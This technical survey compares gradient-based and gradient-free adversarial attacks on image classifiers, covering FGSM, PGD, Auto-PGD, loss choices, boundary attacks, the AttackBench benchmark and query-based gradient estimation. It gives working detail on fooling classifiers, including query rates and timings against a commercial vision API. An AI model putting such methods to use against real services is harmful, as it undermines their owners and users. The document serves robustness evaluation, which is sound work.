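# Gradient-based and gradient-free adversarial attacks: what each reveals about model robustness

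## What attacks measure and how the two classes are defined

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to a model's input that causes a wrong or unwanted output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have built these attacks since about 2014, mostly against image classifiers, to show that a system is open to abuse and to measure how robust a model is. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) divides the attacks into two classes. Gradient-based attacks use the derivatives of the model under attack, while gradient-free attacks do not, and most of the latter work only from the model's outputs. If the two classes find different failures, testing a model with only one may make it look more robust than it is.

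An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. A loss function measures how wrong the output is, given the correct label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. Attackers often prefer the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit and is negative when the classifier is wrong. Training uses backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer, to find how the loss depends on the model's weights. With the weights fixed, the same method gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the picture. These derivatives form the input gradient, which shows the direction to change each pixel value to raise the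 loss and how steeply the loss rises.

The standard example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They moved every pixel value in a photograph up or down by the same amount, following the sign of the input gradient of the image classifier GoogLeNet. The amount was 0.007 in the network's units, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The picture looked the same to a person, but the network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes.

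Goodfellow and colleagues explain the effect with a linear model. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values, with weights of average size *m*. An attacker who shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. With 3,072 values, ε = 0.03 and weights of size 0.05, the score moves by about 4.6. Shifts with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move the score by less than 0.1, so a small change needs well-chosen signs to do harm.

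The limit on the change is the perturbation budget, ε, and a norm fixes how to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the L0 norm counts how many values (or pixels) change at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, give the usual definition: $\hat{x}$ is an adversarial example for a picture $x$ with correct label $y$ if

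$$\arg\max_k f_k(\hat{x}) \neq y, \qquad \|\hat{x}-x\|_p \leq \epsilon, \qquad \hat{x}\in[0,1]^d,$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ and the last condition keeps $\hat{x}$ a valid picture with $d$ values between 0 and 1. A targeted attack asks for more, namely one particular wrong label.

Budgets in different norms allow very different changes. A common budget for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour pictures, is 8/255 in L-infinity. Changing all 3,072 values by that amount gives an L2 length of about 1.74, almost the same as turning a single pixel from black to white (1.73).

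### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right under every permitted change:

$$R(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|x'-x_i\|_p\leq\epsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x')=y_i\big],$$

where $C(x')$ is the predicted label and the bracket equals 1 if that label is correct and 0 otherwise. One bad point inside the budget is enough to strike an image from the count.

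Nobody can check every allowed version of an image. With whole-number pixel values and a budget of 8 steps, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 settings, which gives up to about 10^3780 images. Random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) points out that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion. An attack uses a directed search instead.

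$R_A$ is the share of images that the classifier still gets right after attack A. If A finds a permitted input that the classifier mislabels, the image is certainly not robust. If A finds none, the image may be robust, or A may have missed an adversarial example. $R_A$ is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy $R$, and it is the figure that results tables report as "robust accuracy". *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) makes the same argument using loss instead of accuracy. It defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the true worst-case loss and the loss that the attack reaches. A failed attack does not show how large this gap is. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) observes that known black-box attacks, which work without the model's internals, generally have no guarantee of success.

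Lower bounds on robustness come from certificates, which are proofs that no adversarial example exists within the budget around a particular input. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs when available, but say they are often intractable even for modestly sized networks.

Several attacks together can give a tighter bound than any one of them. The evaluator counts an image as broken if at least one attack breaks it, so the resulting robust accuracy is at most the lowest accuracy under any single attack. It can be much lower if the attacks succeed on different images. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining results image by image in this way rather than comparing averages.

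Some attacks have no fixed budget and look for the smallest change that fools the model. Their results give a robust accuracy at budget ε, which is the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the smallest change found is larger than ε.

### What the attacker may see and what the algorithm uses

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access to the target model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights. A score-based attacker can query the model, which means sending it an input, and read the scores it returns. A decision-based attacker can also query the model but sees only the predicted label. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which surveys 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, adds finer levels, such as access to only the top few scores. It also separates out attackers who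 cannot query the target before submitting the final input, such as a malware author who has no way to test files against the victim's scanner.

An attacker's access to a model limits which algorithms they can use but doesn't determine which one they choose. A developer who has the weights can still run an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels, and evaluators often do this to their own models. Papers tend to treat access and algorithm as a single distinction. For instance, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) assigns one group of attacks to an attacker with gradients and another to an attacker with only outputs.

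An attacker who has the model's weights can also run any black-box attack, but a gradient-based algorithm does not necessarily include the gradient-free ones. PGD, for example, does not contain Square Attack as a special case and may miss adversarial examples that Square Attack finds. This weakens a common argument, made by Carlini and colleagues, that gradient-based attacks should in principle outperform gradient-free ones because white-box attacks are a superset of black-box attacks.

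Eight attacks recur in this literature. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single gradient step, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda picture. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many such steps and brings the picture back within the budget after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses PGD to approximate the worst case during training. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) estimates the gradient from differences between scores, and Uesato and colleagues do the same with SPSA, an optimisation method from 1992. Square Attack recolours random squares of the picture. Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), starts with a badly distorted picture and gradually moves it closer to the original. HopSkipJump works similarly but uses an estimated gradient direction. A transfer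 attack alters the picture using a substitute model and then applies the result to the target.

| Attack | Least access to the target | What the algorithm works from | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | weights | the input gradient, once | gradient-based |
| PGD | weights | the input gradient, at every step | gradient-based |
| ZOO | scores | score differences, coordinate by coordinate | gradient-free (gradient-estimating) |
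| SPSA | scores | score differences along random directions | gradient-free (gradient-estimating) |
| Square Attack | scores | random changes that lower the margin | gradient-free (random-search) |
| Boundary Attack | labels | random steps that keep the label wrong | gradient-free (random-search) |
| HopSkipJump | labels | labels of many nearby points, averaged into a direction | gradient-free (gradient-estimating) |
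| Transfer attack | none | usually the input gradient of a substitute | separate |

Authors disagree about how to classify the attacks in the gradient-estimating rows. Uesato and colleagues and Carlini and colleagues call SPSA and ZOO gradient-free, and *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) does the same for SPSA. Suya and colleagues reserve "gradient-free" for attacks that do not even estimate a gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues count attacks based on finite differences as gradient-based. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) sorts black-box attacks into gradient-based, random-search-based and transfer-based. Whether it is true that gradient-free attacks are weak can therefore depend on which definition a paper uses.

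Attacks that estimate gradients from finite differences could be classed as gradient-based or gradient-free. Such an estimate can fail when the gradient it approximates fails, which is a reason to group ZOO with PGD. But a derivative describes an infinitesimally small region, whereas SPSA measures change over a step of finite length, and Uesato and colleagues consider this difference qualitative.

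From here on, an attack is gradient-based if it backpropagates through the target model, and gradient-free if it does not. Anyone can check this from the code. However, the gradient-free class then includes both gradient estimation and random search. Suya and colleagues report that, on deep networks, gradient estimation is better at finding the smallest change that fools the model, while random search and similar methods tend to do better within a fixed budget, especially in L-infinity.

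Transfer attacks need their own category. They are technically gradient-free because they take no derivatives of the target, but most use the gradients of a substitute model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) describes the pure form, in which the attacker has full access to the substitute and does not query the target while computing the attack. Success depends on how similar the two models are, so Uesato and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a model's resistance to any one transfer attack. In hybrid attacks, a substitute guides a query attack or the target's answers help improve the substitute.

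### Three ways to compare the classes

One way to judge which class is stronger is to compare the best gradient-based attack with the best gradient-free one. Another is to run every attack in one class and count how many additional images the other class breaks. A developer choosing among models may only want to know whether both classes rank the models the same way.

The answers can differ. For example, suppose we run four attacks on 1,000 images that the model classifies correctly before the attacks.

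| Invented attack | Class | Images broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | gradient-based | 300 | 70% |
| Many gradient steps | gradient-based | 520 | 48% |
| Gradient estimation | gradient-free | 350 | 65% |
| Random search | gradient-free | 490 | 51% |

The best attacks of the two classes differ by 3 points, but the spread is 22 points among gradient-based attacks and 14 among gradient-free ones. Gradient-free attacks would therefore appear 19 points stronger if random search were compared with a single gradient step, but 17 points weaker if gradient estimation were compared with many gradient steps.

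The table does not show how many images both classes of attack break, so it does not show how many failures the gradient-free attacks add. The following examples assume that the weaker attack in each class breaks only images that the stronger one also breaks. Random search breaks 490 images, and many gradient steps break 520. If 480 images are in both groups, adding the gradient-free class lowers robust accuracy from 48% to 47%. If only 400 are in both, robust accuracy falls to 39%.

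Attacks can also differ in how they rank models. Suppose three models have 48%, 44% and 40% accuracy under the best gradient-based attack. If random search gives 51%, 47% and 43%, it is a weaker test but produces the same ranking. If it gives 51%, 43% and 46%, the last two models swap places.

Published results vary within each class. Brendel and colleagues compared attacks by the median squared size of the smallest change found, over 250 ImageNet photographs. On the network ResNet-50, three gradient-based attacks scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ (FGSM), 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ (Carlini & Wagner) and 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ (DeepFool). Boundary Attack, a gradient-free attack which uses only the network's output labels, scored 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. FGSM is a weak attack that its inventors never meant as a serious test, but even without it, Carlini & Wagner and DeepFool differ by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.3 between DeepFool and Boundary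 Attack. Gradient-free attacks also differ from one another. When Krone and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per picture against the network Inception-v3, Square Attack succeeded on 99.6% of pictures and SimBA on 84.8%, though both are score-based random searches.

With such large spreads, comparing one attack from each class provides little evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* finds SPSA weaker than PGD on all but one of the kinds of model tested, and concludes that the others are free of gradient masking. A model with gradient masking still has adversarial examples, but its gradients are useless to an attacker. The comparison is reasonable as a first check, but SPSA estimated each gradient from only 16 samples, and a stronger gradient-free attack might have succeeded on images where PGD failed.

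Which class of attack is stronger can also depend on the model. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies attacks that may alter only a few pixels. On models trained against a gradient-based attack of this type, that attack left 75–84% of images unbroken, while a random search left 35–61%. On an ImageNet model of the XCiT family, with 50 pixels to alter, the gradient-based attack was stronger, leaving 30.5% unbroken compared with 40.3% for random search. The paper's own attack uses the gradient to propose changes and keeps a change only if the true loss improves. It counts as gradient-based because it backpropagates through the target model, though the acceptance step comes from random search.

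### Testing for the worst case and defending a service

An evaluator who wants to know the true robust accuracy has no reason to limit an attack. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and running each attack until further iterations stop helping. They consider it normal for a black-box attack to use more than 100,000 queries. For this evaluator, computing resources are the only limit on queries. A gradient-free attack is worth running if it lowers the upper bound on robust accuracy, even if an outsider could not carry it out.

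A company that sells access to a model but keeps the weights private has other concerns: what the model's outputs reveal, how many queries an attack takes, and whether anyone would notice. In 2019, Google's vision service accepted 1,800 requests a minute, according to the HopSkipJump paper. At that rate, an attack that uses 100,000 queries on a single image takes about 56 minutes. In tests by Krone and colleagues, Square Attack needed a median of 67 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which would take just over two seconds at the same rate. Decision-based attacks are easier to detect because they can require tens of thousands of highly similar queries, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes.

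Eykholt and colleagues think the field has neglected this second point of view. They say researchers judge defences as if the model stood alone, while a real attacker must first probe a system whose owner can watch the probing. Some recent defences do start from the service's position. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) both target score-based attacks. Such a defence can be useful even if it removes no adversarial examples, but it is poor evidence of true robust accuracy. It may also give no protection against a transfer attack, which an attacker can prepare before querying the service.

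## How gradient-based attacks work and why they differ

### FGSM: a single step

Gradient-based attacks treat the loss as almost linear over small changes to the input. If $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss $L$ with respect to the $i$-th value of a picture $x$, a small change $\delta$ gives

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i .$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the other values do. The sum is therefore largest when $\delta_i$ is ε wherever $g_i$ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative. This is FGSM:

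$$\hat{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM perturbation is exactly the worst case. Suppose the classifier has weights (2, −1, 0.5), predicts the correct class when its score is positive, and gives some input a score of 0.3. To lower the score, FGSM changes the three input values by −ε, +ε and −ε. The new score is 0.3 − 2ε − ε − 0.5ε, or 0.3 − 3.5ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 0.3/3.5, about 0.086.

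The best change depends on the norm. In L2, the shortest change that brings the score to zero is parallel to the weight vector and has length 0.3/√5.25, or about 0.131. It moves the first input by 0.114 and the third by 0.029. FGSM changes every input by the same amount, so it needs an L2 length of 0.148 to bring the score to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the exact case with a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but the same step still caused a maxout network trained on all ten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training the same kind of network on FGSM examples reduced that error rate to 17.9%. That test did not measure how the network would perform against an attack that takes more than one step.

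Attackers have good reason to try more steps, because the gradient at the start of a step may no longer point the right way by the end. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they follow one linear formula in each small region of the input space and a different one in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that pictures and their FGSM versions lie in different regions, and that the path between them is less linear than a path in a random direction. The paper takes this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear.

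### PGD: many steps and several starts

PGD takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. It begins at a random point within the budget, usually by adding a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value. It then moves every value by a fixed step α in the direction of the gradient's sign. If a value has left the budget, the attack projects it back, which in L-infinity just means clipping it to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. With Π for the projection, the update is

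$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

With ε = 0.03 and α = 0.02, the random start might move a pixel from 0.50 to 0.52. If the derivative there is positive, the next step moves the pixel to 0.54 and the projection brings it back to 0.53. If the derivative at the new picture is negative, the following step moves it to 0.51. FGSM could only have chosen 0.47 or 0.53.

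A single run of PGD moves towards one local maximum of the loss, but there may be a higher one elsewhere. Evaluators therefore repeat the attack from new random starts and count an image as successfully attacked if any run succeeds. Five runs of 100 steps each require 500 gradient computations per image.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* examines these peaks by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks lay far apart, but their loss values were very similar. This led to the influential conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find much higher peaks than PGD, so a network that resists PGD should resist all such attacks. The paper acknowledges that isolated higher peaks might exist, but argues that they would be hard to find with gradients.

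In practice, extra random starts help somewhat. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares two kinds of attention layer in vision models. Using three random starts per image raised PGD's success rate on all four datasets but didn't change how the two kinds of layer compared.

### Auto-PGD: adapting the step size

*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes attacks as combinations of interchangeable parts, such as the starting point and the optimiser. Most attacks that followed PGD can be understood as replacing one or two of its parts.

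An attack's success may depend on its step size. If the step is too small, the attack may stay near its starting point, and if it is too large, the attack may keep jumping over the peak of the loss. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) draws the step size at random and reports better results than standard PGD, with no extra computation, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

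*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces a more systematic fix, Auto-PGD (APGD), which requires the user to choose only the number of steps. APGD starts with a large step size of 2ε and adds some momentum, so each move partly continues the previous one. It can halve the step size at set checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far.

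Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, covering three step sizes, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five starts. Over 43 networks with L-infinity defences, the best fixed-step version left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD left 54.00%. An evaluator who has already tried several step sizes gains less than one percentage point on average from switching to APGD.

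In the same paper, PGD's loss levelled off below APGD's at every fixed step size, even after 1,000 steps, so a plateau is weak evidence that an attack has found the worst case. But the conjecture about PGD held up well on the kind of network it was based on. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, accuracy was 44.81% under the best fixed-step PGD, only slightly higher than the 44.56% under APGD.

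### Changing the loss when cross-entropy saturates

Cross-entropy can fail as a guide when a model is very confident. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i .$$

When $p_y$ is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, and so is every coefficient in this formula. The table shows the effect of multiplying a three-class model's logits by 5 and by 100. The predicted label stays the same for every input, so the model's true robustness does not change.

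| Logits (correct class first) | Probability of correct class | Cross-entropy coefficients | Margin-loss coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867 | −0.133, 0.117, 0.016 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995 | −0.000045, 0.000045, 0.000000002 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 400, 200, 0 | 1 after rounding | 0, 0, 0 after rounding | −1, 1, 0 |

In the middle row, PGD still works because the signed step uses only the gradient's direction. In the last row, the second probability is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to store. The computer rounds it to zero, so the signed step is also zero and PGD stays where it started, which is one form of gradient masking.

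The last column belongs to the margin loss, which is the margin with its sign reversed. Croce and Hein call it the CW loss after Carlini and Wagner. Its coefficients do not depend on the model's confidence. Its value does change with the scale of the logits, however, and Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They propose the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR:

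$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{\text{margin loss}}{z_{\text{1st}}-z_{\text{3rd}}},$$

where $z_{\text{1st}}$ and $z_{\text{3rd}}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For all three rows of the table it equals −0.5, because any rescaling cancels. It needs at least three classes.

For some published defences, measured robustness depended heavily on the loss used in the attack. One CIFAR-10 network, from a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Under all six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, its accuracy was still 78.94%, so it appeared almost immune. With the margin loss, its accuracy fell to between 40.2% and 42.3%. Croce and Hein confirmed that vanishing gradients were the cause by dividing the network's logits by a constant. The gradients reappeared, and PGD with cross-entropy gave a far more accurate estimate of its robustness. The difference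 was larger for a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues, which replaces the usual training loss. Its accuracy stayed above 85% under every version of PGD with cross-entropy but fell below 2% under every version with the margin loss.

Such cases raise the averages. Over the 43 networks, switching APGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered the average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%, a much larger drop than adapting the step size produced. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, the choice of loss usually matters little, and cross-entropy is sometimes the best option. On the network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, robust accuracy was 44.56% with cross-entropy and about 46% with the other two losses.

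Step size and loss can also interact. The next table shows the robust accuracy, under PGD without momentum, of one CIFAR-10 network trained with bilateral adversarial training.

| Loss | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.92% | 60.61% | 54.96% |
| Margin | 59.93% | 58.42% | 52.56% |
| DLR | 61.40% | 53.79% | 38.23% |

All nine results come from PGD with the same number of steps and starts, yet they differ by up to 23.7 points. DLR has almost no advantage over cross-entropy with the smallest step, but almost 17 points with the largest. PGD with a fixed step of 2ε beat APGD with every loss. A step that large sends each pixel value to one end of its permitted range every time, so the attack only tries images with pixel values at those limits. Croce and Hein suggest that this defence makes the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, and that PGD with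 such large steps works as an informed random search.

Readers can therefore conclude little from a comparison between a gradient-free attack and "PGD" without knowing the loss and step size that PGD used. If someone had attacked Pang and colleagues' network with cross-entropy PGD and one good gradient-free attack, the gradient-free attack would have appeared to expose a weakness that gradient-based attacks cannot exploit, even though they exploit it easily with a different loss.

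### Searching for the smallest change

PGD and APGD need a budget in advance. Other attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model.

The best-known is the Carlini & Wagner attack of 2016, which in its usual L2 form minimises a sum of two terms:

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i,\;0\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second pushes the picture across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) describes the attack's use of the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step for each pixel value, and a tanh function, which keeps the values valid without clipping.

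The weight *c* is hard to choose. In the linear example above, with the score as the margin, the best change for a small *c* is −*c*/2 times the model's weights, which lowers the margin from 0.3 to 0.3 − 2.625*c*. At *c* = 0.05 the margin is still 0.169, so the attack fails even though an adversarial example exists. It reaches the boundary only when *c* is at least 0.114. If *c* is much too large, the first term has little effect on the search, and the resulting change may be bigger than necessary. The attack therefore runs several times with different values of *c*, which makes it slow.

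The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) has no weight *c* or step size. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) build on DeepFool, an older method that replaces the decision boundary with a flat approximation and moves straight to it. DeepFool is fast, but it has no mechanism for favouring boundary points near the original picture.

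Each FAB step estimates the distance to every rival class by dividing the difference between two logits by the size of that difference's gradient. In the linear example under L-infinity, this gives the exact distance, 0.3/3.5. The attack selects the closest rival and projects both the current picture and the original onto the flat boundary. It then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, plus a little extra to make sure it crosses. If the label is now wrong, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original and continues. At the end, a short search along the line to the original reduces the change further.

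Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves FAB's distance estimates unchanged, so an overconfident model does not stop it. The paper that introduced FAB therefore describes it as robust to gradient masking, but this holds only for some kinds of masking. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's output jump as the input changes, so a linear approximation of the decision boundary is unreliable. In Croce and Hein's 2020 tests, a version of FAB did not reduce this network's accuracy below the 79.28% it achieved on unaltered images, while APGD with a DLR loss reduced it to 32.34%.

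The attack by Brendel and colleagues, like the same group's gradient-free Boundary Attack, starts on the other side of the boundary, with an image that the model already labels differently from the original. In their tests, this was the nearest such image in the dataset. The attack locates the boundary by halving the line between the two images ten times, then follows the boundary towards the original. At each step, it uses the margin's gradient to estimate which way the boundary runs, then solves a small optimisation problem to get as close as possible to the original while staying on the estimated boundary, within valid pixel values and within a maximum step length.

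Following the decision boundary avoids saturated regions, because the top two classes have equal probability on the boundary and so neither can be close to 1. Brendel and colleagues argue that gradients are most likely to be reliable there, whereas an attack that starts at the original image may get stuck before it reaches the boundary.

They tested the attack on six networks, using 1,000 images for each and trying up to 96 settings for every rival attack. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the median L2 change was 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini & Wagner and 1.59 for DDN, a faster L2 attack. In L-infinity, an undefended ResNet-50 kept 37.0% accuracy under the new attack and 51.0% under PGD, but an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network kept 57.0% and 57.1%. The new L2 attack usually came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini & Wagner often needed several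 hundred.

The new attack was also less sensitive to its settings. Changing its maximum step length a hundredfold in either direction reduced performance by less than 15%, whereas a tenfold change in Carlini & Wagner's learning rate reduced it by almost 50%. The advantage over PGD is harder to interpret, because PGD used cross-entropy and the new attack used the margin. Some of its 14-point advantage on ResNet-50 may come from the loss rather than from following the boundary.

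### AttackBench: comparing attacks and their code

Papers that introduce new attacks usually report that they beat older ones, but each paper chooses its own models, settings and limits on computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared gradient-based attacks under common conditions. It reports testing 20 attacks, though it lists 22, in 102 implementations from six software libraries and the inventors' own code. The targets were five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, some of them undefended. Each attack kept its default settings and could use at most 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting both forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute gradients. For attacks that need a fixed perturbation budget ε, the benchmark searched for the smallest ε at which they succeeded.

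Their measure, optimality, covers all budgets at once. For each attack, they plot robust accuracy against ε and take the area under the curve, which is smaller for a stronger attack. They then build an ideal attack by taking, for each image, the smallest change that any of the tested attacks found. With ρ for the accuracy on unaltered images and $\epsilon_0$ for the budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image, the optimality of attack *a* on one network is

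$$\xi_a=\frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0-\mathrm{area}_a}{\rho\,\epsilon_0-\mathrm{area}_{\mathrm{ideal}}}.$$

An attack that matches the ideal on every image scores 100%, and one that never fools the network scores 0%. For example, if ρ is 0.9, $\epsilon_0$ is 0.1 and the ideal area is 0.03, an attack with an area of 0.042 scores 0.048/0.06, or 80%. The final score is the average over the networks.

| Norm (CIFAR-10) | Implementations | Highest score | Lowest score |
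|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 6 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PDPGD, 39.3% |
| L1 | 21 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD in the library ART, 25.6% |
| L2 | 42 | DDN and APGD, 92.9% | BIM in ART, 22.6% |
| L-infinity | 33 | APGD with target classes, 97.6% | Brendel et al. (2019) in the library Foolbox, 32.0% |

σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN all search for the smallest change, and BIM is essentially PGD without the random start. FGSM scored 62.9% in L-infinity. Most of the leading attacks discard the gradient's size and keep only its direction, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. That pattern fits Croce and Hein's results, but the benchmark did not vary one component at a time. The advantage can also be small: in L-infinity, Foolbox's version of BIM scored 94.6%, only three points below the winner.

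Differences between versions of the same attack were often larger. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, BIM in L2 scored 95% in Foolbox and 0.7% in ART. APGD in L1 scored 90.9% with its inventors' code and 25.6% in ART. Cinà and colleagues trace the APGD gap to a default setting. ART's version restarts five times and the original once, so ART's used up its passes before it could try smaller budgets. The gap might shrink with more computing time.

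On ImageNet, APGD in L-infinity scored 97.0% in the AdvLib library and 39.1% with the original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the original code used cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib uses DLR loss by default. The difference in loss may not fully explain the gap, because the original code scored 97.5% on CIFAR-10.

They also found outright errors. They announce five and list three, all of them crashes:

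- The original code for Brendel and colleagues' attack stops if any image in a batch lacks a misclassified starting point.
- DeepFool in the library TorchAttacks fails on a batch if a label equals the number of classes.
- In Foolbox, the L0 version of FMN, another smallest-change attack, fails during projection.

Some attack code returns the last image it tried instead of the best one. AttackBench corrects for this by keeping its own record of the best image.

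In L-infinity, Foolbox's version of Brendel and colleagues' attack scored 90.7% on one network, where it averaged 634 backward passes per image. On the other four networks, it averaged 23 or fewer and scored between 3.9% and 39.3%. The boundary-following phase barely ran on those four, perhaps because the attack rarely found a usable starting point, so its last place is weak evidence of how well the algorithm works.

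One listed optimality score conflicts with the metric's definition. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the TorchAttacks version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes. It was credited with success on 5.2% of images, apparently those the network already misclassified. An attack that finds nothing should score zero, but this one is listed at 66%. The gaps between working implementations do not depend on such cases.

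These gaps lead evaluators to overestimate a defence's robustness. An evaluator who ran only ART's BIM on the network above would have concluded that fooling it takes far larger changes than it does, and might not have noticed the problem, since the attack eventually succeeded on 93.2% of images. Even an attack with a perfect score could overestimate robustness, because AttackBench contains no gradient-free attacks. Its ideal attack combines the best results of the gradient-based attacks it tested, and a random search might still find smaller changes.

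## How gradient-free attacks work and why they differ

Backpropagation computes the whole input gradient in one forward and one backward pass. The simplest way to estimate it without backpropagation is to change each input value slightly in turn, query the model and measure how much the loss changes. A 224×224 colour picture has 150,528 values, so this forward-difference method takes 150,529 queries, including one for the unaltered picture. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests a minute, a single gradient would take about 84 minutes, and 100 steps of PGD would take almost six days. Gradient-free attacks differ mainly in how they avoid making so many queries.

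### ZOO, NES and SPSA: estimating the gradient

ZOO estimates one derivative at a time, using a small step in each direction:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h},$$

where $f$ is the attack's loss, $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is 0.0001. Stepping both ways makes the estimate more accurate, because the main errors from the curvature of the loss cancel. It also doubles the price of a full gradient, which comes to 536,406 queries for the 299×299 pictures that the network Inception-v3 takes as input.

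In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 values at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and updates only those values, so it never computes a full gradient. For large pictures, Chen and colleagues search for a 32×32 perturbation and enlarge it to fit, which leaves 3,072 values to adjust instead of 268,203. On difficult pictures, the attack later switches to finer grids and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far.

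ZOO uses the loss from the Carlini & Wagner attack but replaces the logits, which an outsider cannot see, with log-probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the loss stays the same unless a probability rounds to zero.

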